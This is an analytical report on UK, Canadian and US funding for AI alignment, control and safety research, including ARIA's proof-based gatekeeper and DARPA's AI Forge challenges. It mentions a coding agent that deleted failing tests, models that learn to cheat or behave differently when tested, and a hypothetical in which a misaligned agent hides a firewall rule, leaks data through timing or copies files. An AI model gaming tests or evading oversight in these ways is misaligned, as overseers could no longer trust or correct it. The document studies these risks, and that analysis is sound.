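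The conflicts extend beyond companies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 awards. Another adviser, Zico Kolter, is on OpenAI's board. The AI Security Institute said that advisers guide the project's direction and research focus, and that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. The advisers' role need not involve scoring proposals. Alignment is a small field, and a fund that excluded everyone connected to an applicant would lose many of its best-informed advisers. Publishing who stepped aside from which decision would be a better safeguard.

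Companies in the coalition could also benefit from the results, regardless of who chose the projects. Grant holders own any intellectual property they develop, but they must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, in principle including those companies. This may be an advantage for safety research, because a technique can protect people only if developers are allowed to use it.

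### The Canadian awards

Canada funded its part of the project through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme. CIFAR advertised the call as one for research on making AI consistent with "human interests and values". This definition is looser than AISI's, but applicants went through AISI's process.

Four Canadian researchers won funding, two at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, and two at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Amii (2026) reported that its two researchers would each receive $165,000 for a year, with an option to extend for another. If those are Canadian dollars, each grant is worth about £90,000, a fifth of the fund's average grant. Both Amii projects also get computing resources.

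Bei Jiang will use statistical methods from other fields to estimate how often language models fail in ways too rare for ordinary tests to catch. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. The project closely matches AISI's research area on probabilistic methods. It is relevant to AISI's priorities if the rare failures include dangerous actions, and less so if they are mostly ordinary mistakes.

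Linglong Kong will test whether continued training can correct a model that has learned to cheat at its task or drifted from its original purpose. This fits AISI's alignment question directly if the correction removes the unwanted behaviour rather than just teaching the model to hide it.

### What four other projects propose

AISI chose three awards to show the portfolio's range, and Stanford publicised others. Publicised projects are probably among the easiest to explain and defend, so the four below cannot be taken as representative of all 60.

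LawZero's project is to build Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion and is less likely to pick up bad behaviour from human writing. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a verifier checks them. These two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the verifier to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible. A system without goals has no reason to attempt a dangerous action, and AISI's alignment question is about preventing such attempts. The plan's weak point is that the two parts could exchange sensible sentences that leave out whatever actually produced the answer.

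Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design and the related field of information design, the economics of who knows what. One strand models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The other studies memory, because a developer can make an AI system forget, which an employer cannot do to an employee. An agent that loses its memory after every session cannot carry a plan into the next one unless it finds somewhere to store it. This would limit a misaligned agent without changing its goals, so the memory strand addresses AISI's control question. The strand on user preferences is a less obvious fit, because it has little to do with collective security unless the model also covers adaptation that does serious harm.

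The third project is clearly about alignment. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy, a professor of management science and engineering, will develop a mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned system that poses catastrophic risk. AISI asked for mitigations, and this model would not itself prevent misalignment. The project still fits if explaining the problem counts as a first step towards solving it, which AISI accepted when it told applicants that research on new threats was eligible. Van Roy is also part of a second award, led by John Duchi, on what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

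The fourth project has the weakest link to the scope. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. An ordinary optimiser behaves roughly like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and settles in one valley, and which one is hard to predict. Energy Conserving Descent, which Silverstein developed with G. Bruno De Luca, removes the friction. The ball keeps moving, and its path follows a known probability distribution, so researchers should be able to calculate how likely training is to end in each region.

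Silverstein and Ganguli hope to use this to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. To do that, they also need to know which regions contain the aligned models. If 30% of the probability lies on aligned models but nobody can tell them from the rest, knowing the distribution helps very little. The project could therefore succeed as mathematics without helping alignment.

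The work could also make AI more capable. The team will test whether a change to the attention blocks, the part of a model that relates words to one another, speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, any developer could use the change to train a stronger model for the same money, whether or not that model is aligned. None of AISI's five published criteria covers whether a project could make AI more capable. The feasibility criterion mentions risks and mitigation, but in context this seems to mean risks to the project's completion.

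A reasonable reply is that companies are unlikely to adopt a safer optimiser that trains worse models, so it may have to perform well for its safety benefit to reach use. This argument is stronger if the steering works. If only the speed-up works, an alignment fund will have paid for general AI research. The final report should make clear whether the steering worked or only the speed-up did.

It is too early to judge many of the awards. A two-year project that began in March 2026 will run until early 2028. Each team must send AISI a final report, which AISI will check against the agreed outcomes. Publication rules vary by project and funder, so some findings may reach the public later than others, or not at all.

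### The missing second round

In March 2026, AISI still said on its research priorities page that it expected the second round that summer. By August, it had withdrawn that statement on its home page, though it still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

AISI gave no reason there. The simplest explanation is that the first round used up the £27 million and a second needed new contributions. The government had promised the second round without announcing any. AISI may also have wanted to see some results first, or lacked the staff to review hundreds of applications while supervising 60 projects. It has published nothing that favours one explanation over the others.

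The home page directs researchers to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page. In May 2026 that page described two schemes, neither of which replaced the Alignment Project. The Systemic Safety Grants, which support work on society's resilience to AI, had closed after selecting 20 projects. The Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, less than half the Alignment Project's average, and concentrates on security problems such as cyber-attacks, misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. It accepts other ideas about safe AI, so alignment researchers could apply, but they would be competing under criteria designed for security research.

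The change was hardest on the applicants AISI had rejected, because in 2025 it had told them they could revise their proposals and reapply in a future round.

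## ARIA's Safeguarded AI and its move to cybersecurity

With the Stanford optimiser, AISI took a chance on mathematics that might not help alignment. ARIA takes that chance with all of Safeguarded AI, because it chose the method first. The theory teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* include one at University College London working on string diagrams for probabilistic processes and an independent researcher working on "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". Category theory is a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Another project is titled "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety". The teams share a set of tools more than a view of what could go wrong with AI.

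Between November 2025 and May 2026, ARIA shifted its Safeguarded AI programme from proving properties of AI systems to proving properties of the software those systems write. It kept its researchers through the change, as a funder can when it defines its scope by the methods it funds.

### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wrote ARIA's original thesis in early 2024. It criticises how developers test AI models by putting a finite set of questions to a model, or asking skilled people to provoke dangerous answers, and then releasing the model if little goes wrong. Such tests can prove that there is a problem, but finding none proves very little, since users will try things the testers didn't. Dalrymple instead wanted a guarantee that for every starting condition C in a defined set I, which may be infinite, the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most p.

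The design begins with a mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI will work. Experts write this model with help from AI systems, which ARIA planned to keep at roughly human level, and people review every change. The experts then write a safety specification in the same language, stating which outcomes to avoid and how unlikely each must be.

Next, a much more powerful AI trains a controller for the task and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. Nobody has to trust this AI, because it must produce a certificate, a version of the proof detailed enough for a program to check. This program, the proof checker, is simple enough for people to verify. If the certificate passes, the operator can deploy the controller; otherwise, the AI has to try again. ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper.

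Dalrymple also described a version that checks actions one at a time, for controllers too complicated to prove safe in advance. Before each action, a verifier checks whether a simpler backup controller could return the system to a safe state afterwards. If the verifier can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

ARIA's sample specification puts a limit of one in 10,000 on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Because the comparison is with doing nothing, the controller is held responsible for a blackout if it cuts off a hospital to balance the grid, but not if a storm brings down the only power line into a village.

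### A bound for a power grid

In 2024, ARIA suggested grid balancing as one use. Suppose an AI controller decides how much spare generating capacity to hold for the next hour, in case demand exceeds the forecast. In the model, the forecast error follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation σ between 2 and 4 megawatts (MW). The specification requires the probability of a shortage in any hour to be at most one in 10,000 for every σ in that range. If the controller holds R MW in reserve, the probability of a shortage is 1 − Φ(R/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations.

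The controller first proposes 12 MW. In calm weather, when σ is 2, this is six standard deviations and a shortage would happen about once in a billion hours, so months of testing in calm weather would find nothing wrong. When σ is 4, 12 MW is only three standard deviations and the probability of a shortage is 0.00135, more than 13 times the limit, so no valid certificate exists. At 15 MW, the worst case is 3.75 standard deviations and a probability of 0.000088, which is within the limit. The certificate can be short because the risk rises with σ, so a proof for σ = 4 also covers every smaller value.

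Even with a correct proof, the town can lose power if the model is wrong. If a heatwave pushes σ to 6, the probability of a shortage with 15 MW in reserve is 0.6%, about 62 times the limit. The proof doesn't cover such a day because the model excludes it. The specification can also be wrong. A limit of one in 10,000 per hour permits nearly one shortage a year on average, because a year has 8,760 hours. A proof checker can't determine whether the operator should instead set the limit at one in 10,000 per year, which would require about 22.4 MW in reserve.

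A real grid has thousands of interacting parts, and a neural network might control it, so finding the proof would be far harder. A valid proof could still mislead in the same two ways.

### What ARIA called the work

The main text of the 2024 thesis never describes this work as alignment. Dalrymple wrote about "quantitative safety guarantees" and about defending humanity against "rogue AIs". When ARIA (2024) announced the programme, its chief executive, Ilan Gur, said that a successful demonstration would "materially change how we think about AI safety". In April 2025 ARIA described the programme's goal as "a new era for AI safety". The summaries of past calls on ARIA's funding page do not call the work alignment either.

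ARIA does use "alignment" in other senses. It funded six teams of social scientists, lawyers and philosophers to study how specifications could be "aligned with societal values", which is close to the usual meaning but applies to documents rather than AI systems. In the 2026 call, "alignment" means how well a set of projects fits the programme's goals.

So people who call Safeguarded AI an alignment programme are applying the label themselves, though ARIA doesn't seem to object. The hidden search keywords for ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, a page about smaller grants in the same field, include "ai alignment seed grants uk", although the visible text never mentions AI alignment. ARIA presumably expects some people searching for alignment funding to want its grants.

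The gatekeeper mostly addresses control, one of the Alignment Project's two questions. Even a controller whose goal was to black out the town could not get a valid certificate for doing so, as long as the model and specification were right. One part of the plan was closer to alignment in the narrow sense. When the checker found a situation in which a controller broke the specification, that counterexample would go back into training so that the next version behaved better. ARIA placed this work in the machine-learning area, which it later cancelled.

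### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA had divided the original programme into three technical areas and paired each with an objection that it expected from sceptics.

| Area in 2024 | Objection ARIA wanted to answer | What ARIA did with the area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Expanded it and renamed it Tooling |
| Machine learning | A provably safe system could not compete economically | Cancelled it and moved £18 million to Tooling |
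| Applications | Nobody would use such a system in practice | Redirected it to cybersecurity |

ARIA planned to give the £18 million to a single non-profit and offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals, but it cancelled the call shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by ARIA, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think that ARIA would probably reject all the applicants, because many of the capabilities it wanted to pay for would soon arrive "by default". When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

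Part of that forecast has held up well. Eleven months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. Formal verification of this kind used to take experts years. But these proofs concern ordinary software, and ARIA's machine-learning area was also supposed to produce neural controllers that are easy to verify. Progress in verifying software libraries is weak evidence that such controllers will also arrive without public money.

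The transfer added £18 million to Tooling, about doubling what two earlier calls had offered. ARIA's first theory call was worth £3.5 million, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, put the call for the software platform and its interface at £14.2 million.

ARIA next changed its work on applications. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working in that area, and ARIA had planned a second phase to use AI with safety guarantees in physical systems. ARIA dropped the second phase but let the existing projects finish. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than the general-purpose chat interface, but said that events had since disproved the idea that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Customers have much less reason to use a very powerful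 model through a gatekeeper if they can open a chat window instead. ARIA's explanation therefore gives some support to the third objection in the table, that the economy would adopt mainstream AI.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director and wrote version 2.0 of the thesis in May 2026. In it, ARIA says it moved the programme to cybersecurity because AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

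The second reason better explains why the programme moved away from AI systems themselves. At his most ambitious, Dalrymple hoped in 2024 that the leading players would agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement could hold because no player would gain by being the only one to leave. This required the players to reach safety from rogue AI in under 15 years, and the guaranteed systems to earn more than 5% of what unconstrained AI could earn in the meantime. Without an agreement, a gatekeeper around one company's AI does not protect anyone from another company's AI. Hardening a water plant makes it more difficult to attack regardless of who owns the attacking AI, so ARIA turned to what it calls societal resilience.

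Little changed for the theorists. ARIA told them that their contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. This was possible because a mathematical language for describing uncertain systems is useful for both power grids and firewalls. The Alignment Project could not switch to cybersecurity so easily, because research such as psychological studies of how people misjudge persuasive chatbots is of little use in building firewalls.

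### The cybersecurity call

The programme now has two technical areas, Tooling and Applications, and will run until the end of 2027. Tooling covers theory, infrastructure for many AI agents to store and check proofs, ways for people to audit the results, and the question of whose preferences the specifications should reflect. Applications covers tests of the methods on real systems, starting with cybersecurity.

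On 20 May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call under Applications. It offered about £2.5–3.5 million to each of three to six Blue Teams, which build software components and prove their key security properties, and £2–3 million to one Red Team, which attacks those components. The teams work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team spends six weeks building components and proving their properties, and the Red Team then spends a week trying to break them. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results of the attack and agrees a new target with ARIA. Each team typically has two to four people and can budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing.

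One suggested target is the part of an SSH server that handles incoming connections. Administrators use SSH to log in to remote machines, and a bug in this part may give an attacker control of many of them. The team would have to prove that a stranger who sends arbitrary data to the server cannot get in without authorisation or make the server malfunction.

Proofs like this have been too expensive for most software. ARIA notes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one and a half lines per working day. It hopes that AI will change this, and cites a 2025 benchmark in which existing language models had to write verified programs from specifications alone. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in a language called Dafny, but on only 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A team's choice of language could therefore matter as much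 as its choice of model, although the tasks also differed between languages.

ARIA still selects projects by method in this call. It rejects those without meaningful formal assurances and warns that proposals are unlikely to win unless AI is central to them. But it now also selects by purpose, rejecting pure tooling projects and any project without a plausible route into use. A category theorist with no product could win funding from the first theory call but would have little chance in this one.

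By October 2026 ARIA had announced eight projects, with funding it puts at £22 million. That is an average of £2.75 million each and 37% of the programme's £59 million. Both the funding and the number of teams exceed what the call had promised. ARIA describes the projects as ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. A further round closed on 31 October, and Innovate UK Business Connect gave 30 November as the date for decisions. ARIA warned that it might make no awards in that round. By late November ARIA's list of the programme's team no longer included Ammann and did not name another director.

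ARIA is supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, and it cancelled the machine-learning area because companies were making progress on it anyway. Anthropic's 123 libraries suggest that the same may now be true of verified software. ARIA's best justification for the funding is probably the terms of the call, which require teams to publish their specifications and proofs, submit to an independent Red Team every eight weeks and raise their ambitions as the tools improve. A company has less reason to do all of that for software it doesn't sell.

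### Objections to relying on proof

The idea of proving software secure is old, as are doubts about it. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) argues against a general optimism about AI and security, but two of its objections apply to Safeguarded AI. One is that specifications never perfectly state what people want. The other is that modern programs belong to large systems spread across organisations that don't share their code, so nobody can verify the whole without dangerous simplifications. In the grid example, the first problem arises if the operator writes the wrong limit, and the second if the model leaves out the heatwave.

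ARIA largely concedes both points. According to the call, it is hiring a Red Team because a specification may be incomplete and the threat model may omit real attacks. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, told potential applicants that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". But ARIA argues that patching bugs one at a time is worse. Defenders must find each bug before an attacker does, then install the fix on systems that can't easily stop running, whereas a proof can remove a whole class of bugs at once.

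That reply works better for some properties than for others. "No input can make this program read memory that doesn't belong to it" means the same thing for a bank and a hospital, so a specification can state it without describing what either one does. To specify "Only the right people can open this record", someone has to know who the right people are. Saxe similarly distinguishes bugs that need social context to recognise from bugs that don't. Proof should work well on the second kind, and there are plenty of them.

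The objections therefore weaken the 2024 design more than the 2026 one. A grid controller needs a model of weather, demand and machinery, any of which can behave in ways the model doesn't anticipate. A program's behaviour follows from its code and hardware, which people can in principle describe completely. ARIA limits this argument to what it calls pure cyber, attacks that work only by sending data to a machine. This excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave more than half of the losses.

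### Whether the programme left alignment

The pivot can be read as a departure from alignment. In 2024 ARIA wanted to verify an AI controller, but in 2026 it more often wants to verify ordinary software that an AI helped to write, such as an SSH server, which has no goals to align. One way to classify a project is to ask whether it would still be worth funding if no AI system ever acted against its user's wishes. A verified SSH server would be just as valuable, because criminals would still use AI systems to attack it. Work on containing AI agents would lose much of its purpose. By this test, most of the targets ARIA suggests are security research, and agent containment is control research in the Alignment Project's sense.

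In the call, ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". If a small proof checker can confirm a result, it doesn't matter whether the AI that produced it was honest. On this view, verified software is one of the few things people can safely accept from a system that might be working against them, so the programme is relevant to alignment even when it produces a firewall.

Suppose a misaligned agent writes a firewall and hides a rule in it that lets the agent's own messages through. If the specification requires that no message pass unless the owner's policy allows it, no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the firewall. The owner doesn't have to find the hidden rule or understand why the agent put it there. This helps because a person can read two pages of specification more carefully than 10,000 lines of code. But the agent might instead leak secrets by making the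 firewall answer slightly faster or slower, and if the specification doesn't cover timing, the checker will still accept the proof. The agent could also copy files from the developer's computer while it works, which a proof about the firewall doesn't address.

The argument is weaker still if an AI helps to write the specification, as ARIA expects, because the AI is untrusted and the specification is the one document that people have to get right. ARIA recognises that people would be placing most of their trust in the specification, which is why Tooling includes ways for them to audit specifications and expose hidden assumptions.

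Dalrymple suggested a more direct benefit, which is that AI companies could use the proof tools in training, rewarding a model when the checker accepts its proof. The coding agent that deleted failing tests would find it much harder to cheat a checker that requires a proof for every possible input, provided it couldn't edit the specification. Models trained this way might learn fewer bad habits, which would help with alignment in the narrow sense. They would also get better at general formal reasoning, which Dalrymple presented as an attraction for the companies. The toolkit is open source, so ARIA can't control which of these purposes people use it for.

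On balance, the departure reading fits the cybersecurity awards better, except for agent containment. The other reading fits Tooling, but the original gatekeeper already relied on checking the work of an AI that nobody had to trust, so the pivot didn't add this. ARIA gave up its plan to train AI systems that provably stay within a specification, and its hope that everyone would agree to use them.

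Ammann's thesis also treats alignment as something the programme needs others to provide. Ammann acknowledges that how much help ARIA can get from AI agents "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". ARIA therefore plans to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether it should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

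## How the United States funds similar work under other names

Like ARIA, the US government funds research relevant to alignment but mostly doesn't use the word. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House used the terms interpretability, control and robustness, and DARPA kept them when it set up AI Forge.

### What the White House asked for

The research passage is one of fifteen sections on innovation, and its heading on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page is "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". According to the plan, engineers know in general how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model hard to predict, and so hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The White House therefore presented the research as a way to use AI more fully in national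 security.

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a research programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness, which became AI Forge. It also recommended that the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal investment in AI research, give priority to these subjects, and that several agencies hold a hackathon where American academics test AI systems for security holes and other weaknesses. The White House did not specify funding for any of these recommendations.

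AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan's policy sections in an online archive of AI laws, contains the noun "alignment" three times, never in the sense of making AI systems do what people intend. One use concerns workforce investment and another concerns allied countries' export controls. In the other, the White House tells US CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". This use does describe how an AI system behaves, but a chatbot that repeats those talking points may be doing what its developer intends and still do badly in the American evaluation.

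In January 2026, before a hearing on the plan, congressional staff explained the three chosen terms to members in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). It describes AI control as ensuring that AI systems "remain in human control", and robustness as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. On that reading, an operator who can always switch a system off controls it, even if the system misunderstands every instruction. DARPA published a more demanding definition five months later.

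### How close DARPA's "control" comes to alignment

DARPA defines AI control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". It adds that these techniques should let people specify goals, prevent unintended behaviour, correct systems quickly and extend their oversight as AI becomes more capable. Nearly all of this has a counterpart in AISI's definition of alignment.

| Element | AISI on alignment | DARPA on AI control |
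| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Systems operate according to our goals | Systems reliably carry out human intent |
| Side effects | No unintended or harmful behaviour | No unintended behaviour |
| Oversight | Systems stay under human oversight and control | Oversight grows with capability, and people can correct systems quickly |

DARPA's definition differs from AISI's mainly in leaving out harm. Suppose an officer tells a logistics agent to get fuel to a base by morning, and the agent diverts a tanker bound for a town's hospital. If the officer didn't want that, the agent has failed under both definitions. If the officer knew about the hospital and accepted the consequences, the agent has reliably carried out human intent and hasn't failed under DARPA's definition, but its behaviour could still count as harmful under AISI's.

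In three of its five control challenges, DARPA writes of "operator intent". A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people has to weigh what the user wants against what the company and everyone else want. A military operator works under orders and law, so DARPA may have thought the chain of command already settles whose intent counts. DARPA does not discuss what a system should do when an operator's wishes conflict with a commander's.

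### Misalignment inside the challenges

DARPA's June 2026 list had fifteen challenges, five under each subject. The second round has nine, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*.

| Subject | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability | Causes of a model's decisions; causes of failures after long use; automated explanations; tracing what agents do; evaluating AI for science | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
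| Control | Steerable models; records of a system's origins; containing agents; correcting agents as they work; tests that predict performance | Enforcing authorised limits; checking steerability as objectives change; controlling automated research |
| Adversarial robustness | Tampered training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; benchmarks | Resisting adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available through a compromise |
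| AI assurance | None | Checking science beyond human expertise; justifying continued trust in a system |

DARPA's challenge on steerable models includes goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, the two failures that motivate much alignment research. DARPA wants a model that can estimate its own uncertainty and request help when the stakes are high.

The value of such a model depends on how well it estimates its own chance of error. Suppose an agent is clearing a shared drive. Repairing the damage from deleting the wrong folder would take 1,000 minutes, and asking its operator first takes five. If the chance of a mistake is p, the agent should ask when 1,000p is greater than five, which means when p is above 0.5%. An agent that correctly estimates the chance at 1% expects to lose ten minutes by going ahead, so it asks. An overconfident agent that estimates it at 0.1% expects to lose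 only one minute, so it deletes the folder without asking.

Better estimates of uncertainty would fix that mistake but not every kind of misalignment. If training has left the agent with the goal of making the drive as empty as possible, it may be certain that deleting the folder serves that goal, and so have no reason to ask. DARPA seems to recognise this, since it also wants tests of whether the model follows its operator's intent.

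DARPA explicitly refers to "internal misalignment" in the challenge on containment, and defines it as an agent's learned goals diverging from what the operator intends. It gives this as one reason operators should not assume that an agent is trustworthy. The challenge closely resembles AISI's control question because it aims to prevent harm even if the agent attempts it. The challenge on predictive tests also covers agents that behave differently when they realise they are being tested, and DARPA asks researchers to probe for deception and goal drift.

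So DARPA names the fault but avoids calling its absence "alignment". Elsewhere in the same document, it uses "aligned" to mean in agreement with something. University teams should develop "well-aligned ideas", meaning ideas that fit the challenges, and in the conclusion DARPA hopes for AI whose performance is "aligned with our national security interests". A system could meet the alignment researcher's standard and fail DARPA's, for instance by faithfully carrying out an order that turns out to damage the country.

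The five robustness challenges are less closely related to alignment. They would all be worth funding even if no AI system ever acted against its user's wishes, because people would still tamper with training data and attack deployed systems. A third of DARPA's first list is security research by the test that separates ARIA's security projects from its work on AI agents. Security and alignment overlap somewhat, because a model with a hidden backdoor (a trigger that makes it misbehave) looks much like a misaligned one to its user.

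The meaning of "control" may already be shifting. For the second round, GovSignals summarises the subject as whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as missions change and AI capabilities grow. This wording is closer to the House committee's description than to the idea of carrying out intent. It is one line on a website, not a new definition, but anyone comparing control awards between rounds should check whether the word's meaning has changed.

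### Who could enter the first round

On 1 June, before inviting proposals, DARPA issued *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for universities to describe what they could offer. Each university could submit one response of up to eight pages, with approval from a vice president for research or someone of similar rank. Universities had to rank the three subjects by interest and explain their expertise in each. DARPA also asked whether they could support classified research, what partnerships they had with defence companies, and whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of selection.

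A university without defence contracts would have had less to write in response to the request, however good its work on how models learn goals. But the request was not an application, and universities did not need a federal contract to join the forum through which AI Forge issues its calls. By late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, roughly the number of responses to the request, so AI Forge seems to have kept most of the universities that first showed an interest.

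Co-leaders, like lead researchers, must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on an H-1B visa, which is for skilled foreign workers, can be a technical lead but cannot lead or co-lead the project. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a justification form and two identity documents, and needs approval before taking part in the pitch phase. AISI had no nationality rule, and several of its awards went to researchers at American universities.

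The Alignment Project gave Bei Jiang an award to estimate how often language models fail in very rare ways. Under the topic of predictive tests, DARPA seeks methods to estimate "the risk of rare but catastrophic failures", which is almost the same work. However, Jiang works at a Canadian institute, which could not be the main applicant for the DARPA funding.

DARPA told universities not to respond if they could not agree to share the intellectual property they created, and GovSignals now tells applicants to use permissive open-source licences. An alignment researcher in Toronto may therefore be able to use the software from an AI Forge project even though they were not eligible to lead it.

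### Money and progress so far

In its June request, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. The first-round cap of $1.5 million per project covers labour and overheads but not computing, which applicants estimate separately. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, the average Alignment Project award is about $600,000. One AI Forge team could therefore spend two and a half times as much in twelve months as the average Alignment Project team receives for up to two years.

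The whole programme is probably smaller than the Alignment Project, which has roughly $36 million. Matching that would take 24 awards at the cap, more than "several" usually means. If all 129 institutions entered a round and six won, the success rate would be under 5%. AISI funded at most 7.5% of its applications, but universities had not each selected a single proposal before applying to AISI.

It is too early to judge AI Forge by what it has funded. By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first round as closed, and its public counter showed no active projects. On 24 October, DARPA's programme page still listed no awards. A month later, GovSignals had published the second-round challenges, but the date it gave for the next schedule, 23 October, had already passed.

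Teams that lost in the first round can revise their ideas and apply again if the work fits one of the new challenges. No second-round challenge names the security of systems that keep learning, so a team that proposed work on that subject would now have to present it as resisting attackers or recovering from a compromise. Revising the list of challenges every six months keeps it current but also gives universities a reason to relabel work they have already planned.

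### What changes when the military is the customer

GovSignals lists thirteen government sponsors for AI Forge. Only NSF and US CAISI are civilian bodies. The others are military and intelligence organisations, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. They need AI that works at the speed of their operations, so DARPA wants ways to contain and correct agents without making missions less effective.

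AISI's economists start from a different question, which is how much usefulness people should give up to make harm less likely. DARPA accepts trade-offs with performance in the containment challenge. But a team whose best result was that commanders should not use a certain kind of agent at all would have trouble presenting it as a success to a council that represents future users.

The clearest example is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. Evidence about its alignment can therefore go out of date, since a system tested on Monday may behave differently by Friday, after learning from four more days of data. Some researchers might conclude that nobody should use such systems where lives are at stake. In the first-round list, DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and invites research on protecting the learning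 process from attackers. This leaves little room for research on whether the benefits do outweigh the risks.

The challenge on AI for science is more of a mix of capabilities and alignment work. DARPA wants to advance systems that can plan and carry out research, which is capabilities work. It also wants ways to check the systems' results when their knowledge exceeds that of any human expert, which is the scalable oversight problem behind AISI's interest in debate. A complexity theorist could reasonably apply. DARPA also asks for ways to combine uncertain human and AI judgements, so a psychologist who studies how much weight to give uncertain raters could reasonably apply too.

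NSF also emphasised capabilities, though one might expect it to be the sponsor that cares most about basic science. In NSF's announcement of the programme, assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. Better reliability can fairly count as a capability. But alignment researchers often worry about making AI more powerful before anyone knows how to make it safe, and neither NSF nor DARPA raised that concern when they launched the programme.

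DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect these problems because they offer no quick commercial return. Marge (2026) made the same case in slides for a conference talk, saying that the market would not solve the problem "organically". The argument is convincing for some of the problems. For example, few companies need to stop an agent from carrying information between classification levels, one of DARPA's stated uses for containment.

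This argument is less convincing for steerable models, because a company whose coding agent deletes failing tests will lose customers. OpenAI has also put £5.6 million into outside alignment research. DARPA's better argument is that the research is "pre-competitive", meaning that rival companies can all use the results. A company that funds a general method of detecting misaligned goals gives its competitors much of the benefit, so it may invest too little even if it badly wants the method.

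### Whether neutral names help

Avoiding the word "alignment" makes good political sense in Washington. In the same Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also wanted the government to buy models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". According to the House Science Committee, an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" came out the same day. Researchers often describe alignment as giving AI human values, and an official who had just read that order might well ask whose values they meant, a question that "adversarial robustness" is unlikely to raise.

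Technical names also last through reorganisations. US CAISI has changed its name again since the White House published the plan, while the first three AI Forge subjects have kept theirs.

Nobody in the White House or DARPA has publicly given politics as the reason for these names. Interpretability and robustness were established research fields long before 2025, and the plan's drafters may have chosen words that defence officials would understand. DARPA's list also counts against the political explanation, because an agency that thought the word "alignment" was dangerous would be unlikely to print "internal misalignment" in a public guide for applicants.

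The opposing argument is that the names narrow the research. A scope of interpretability, control and robustness has no obvious place for studies of how an AI system should treat people who are affected by its actions but do not operate it, or of what to do when users disagree. In the Alignment Project, Bergemann and Morris are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences. They work at American universities, but none of DARPA's fifteen challenges clearly matches that part of their project. Ben Van Roy's mathematical model of how training produces misaligned systems is a closer match, under steerable models, though DARPA would also expect tests and a demonstration within a year.

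The names probably explain only a small part of this. The customer and the one-year deadline seem to exclude more alignment research than the vocabulary does. If DARPA had called the programme "AI Alignment" but still drawn up the challenges with the same companies and defence agencies, it would most likely have produced much the same list. AISI used the word "alignment" and still limited its priorities to collective security. DARPA included goal misspecification, deception and scalable oversight under neutral headings.

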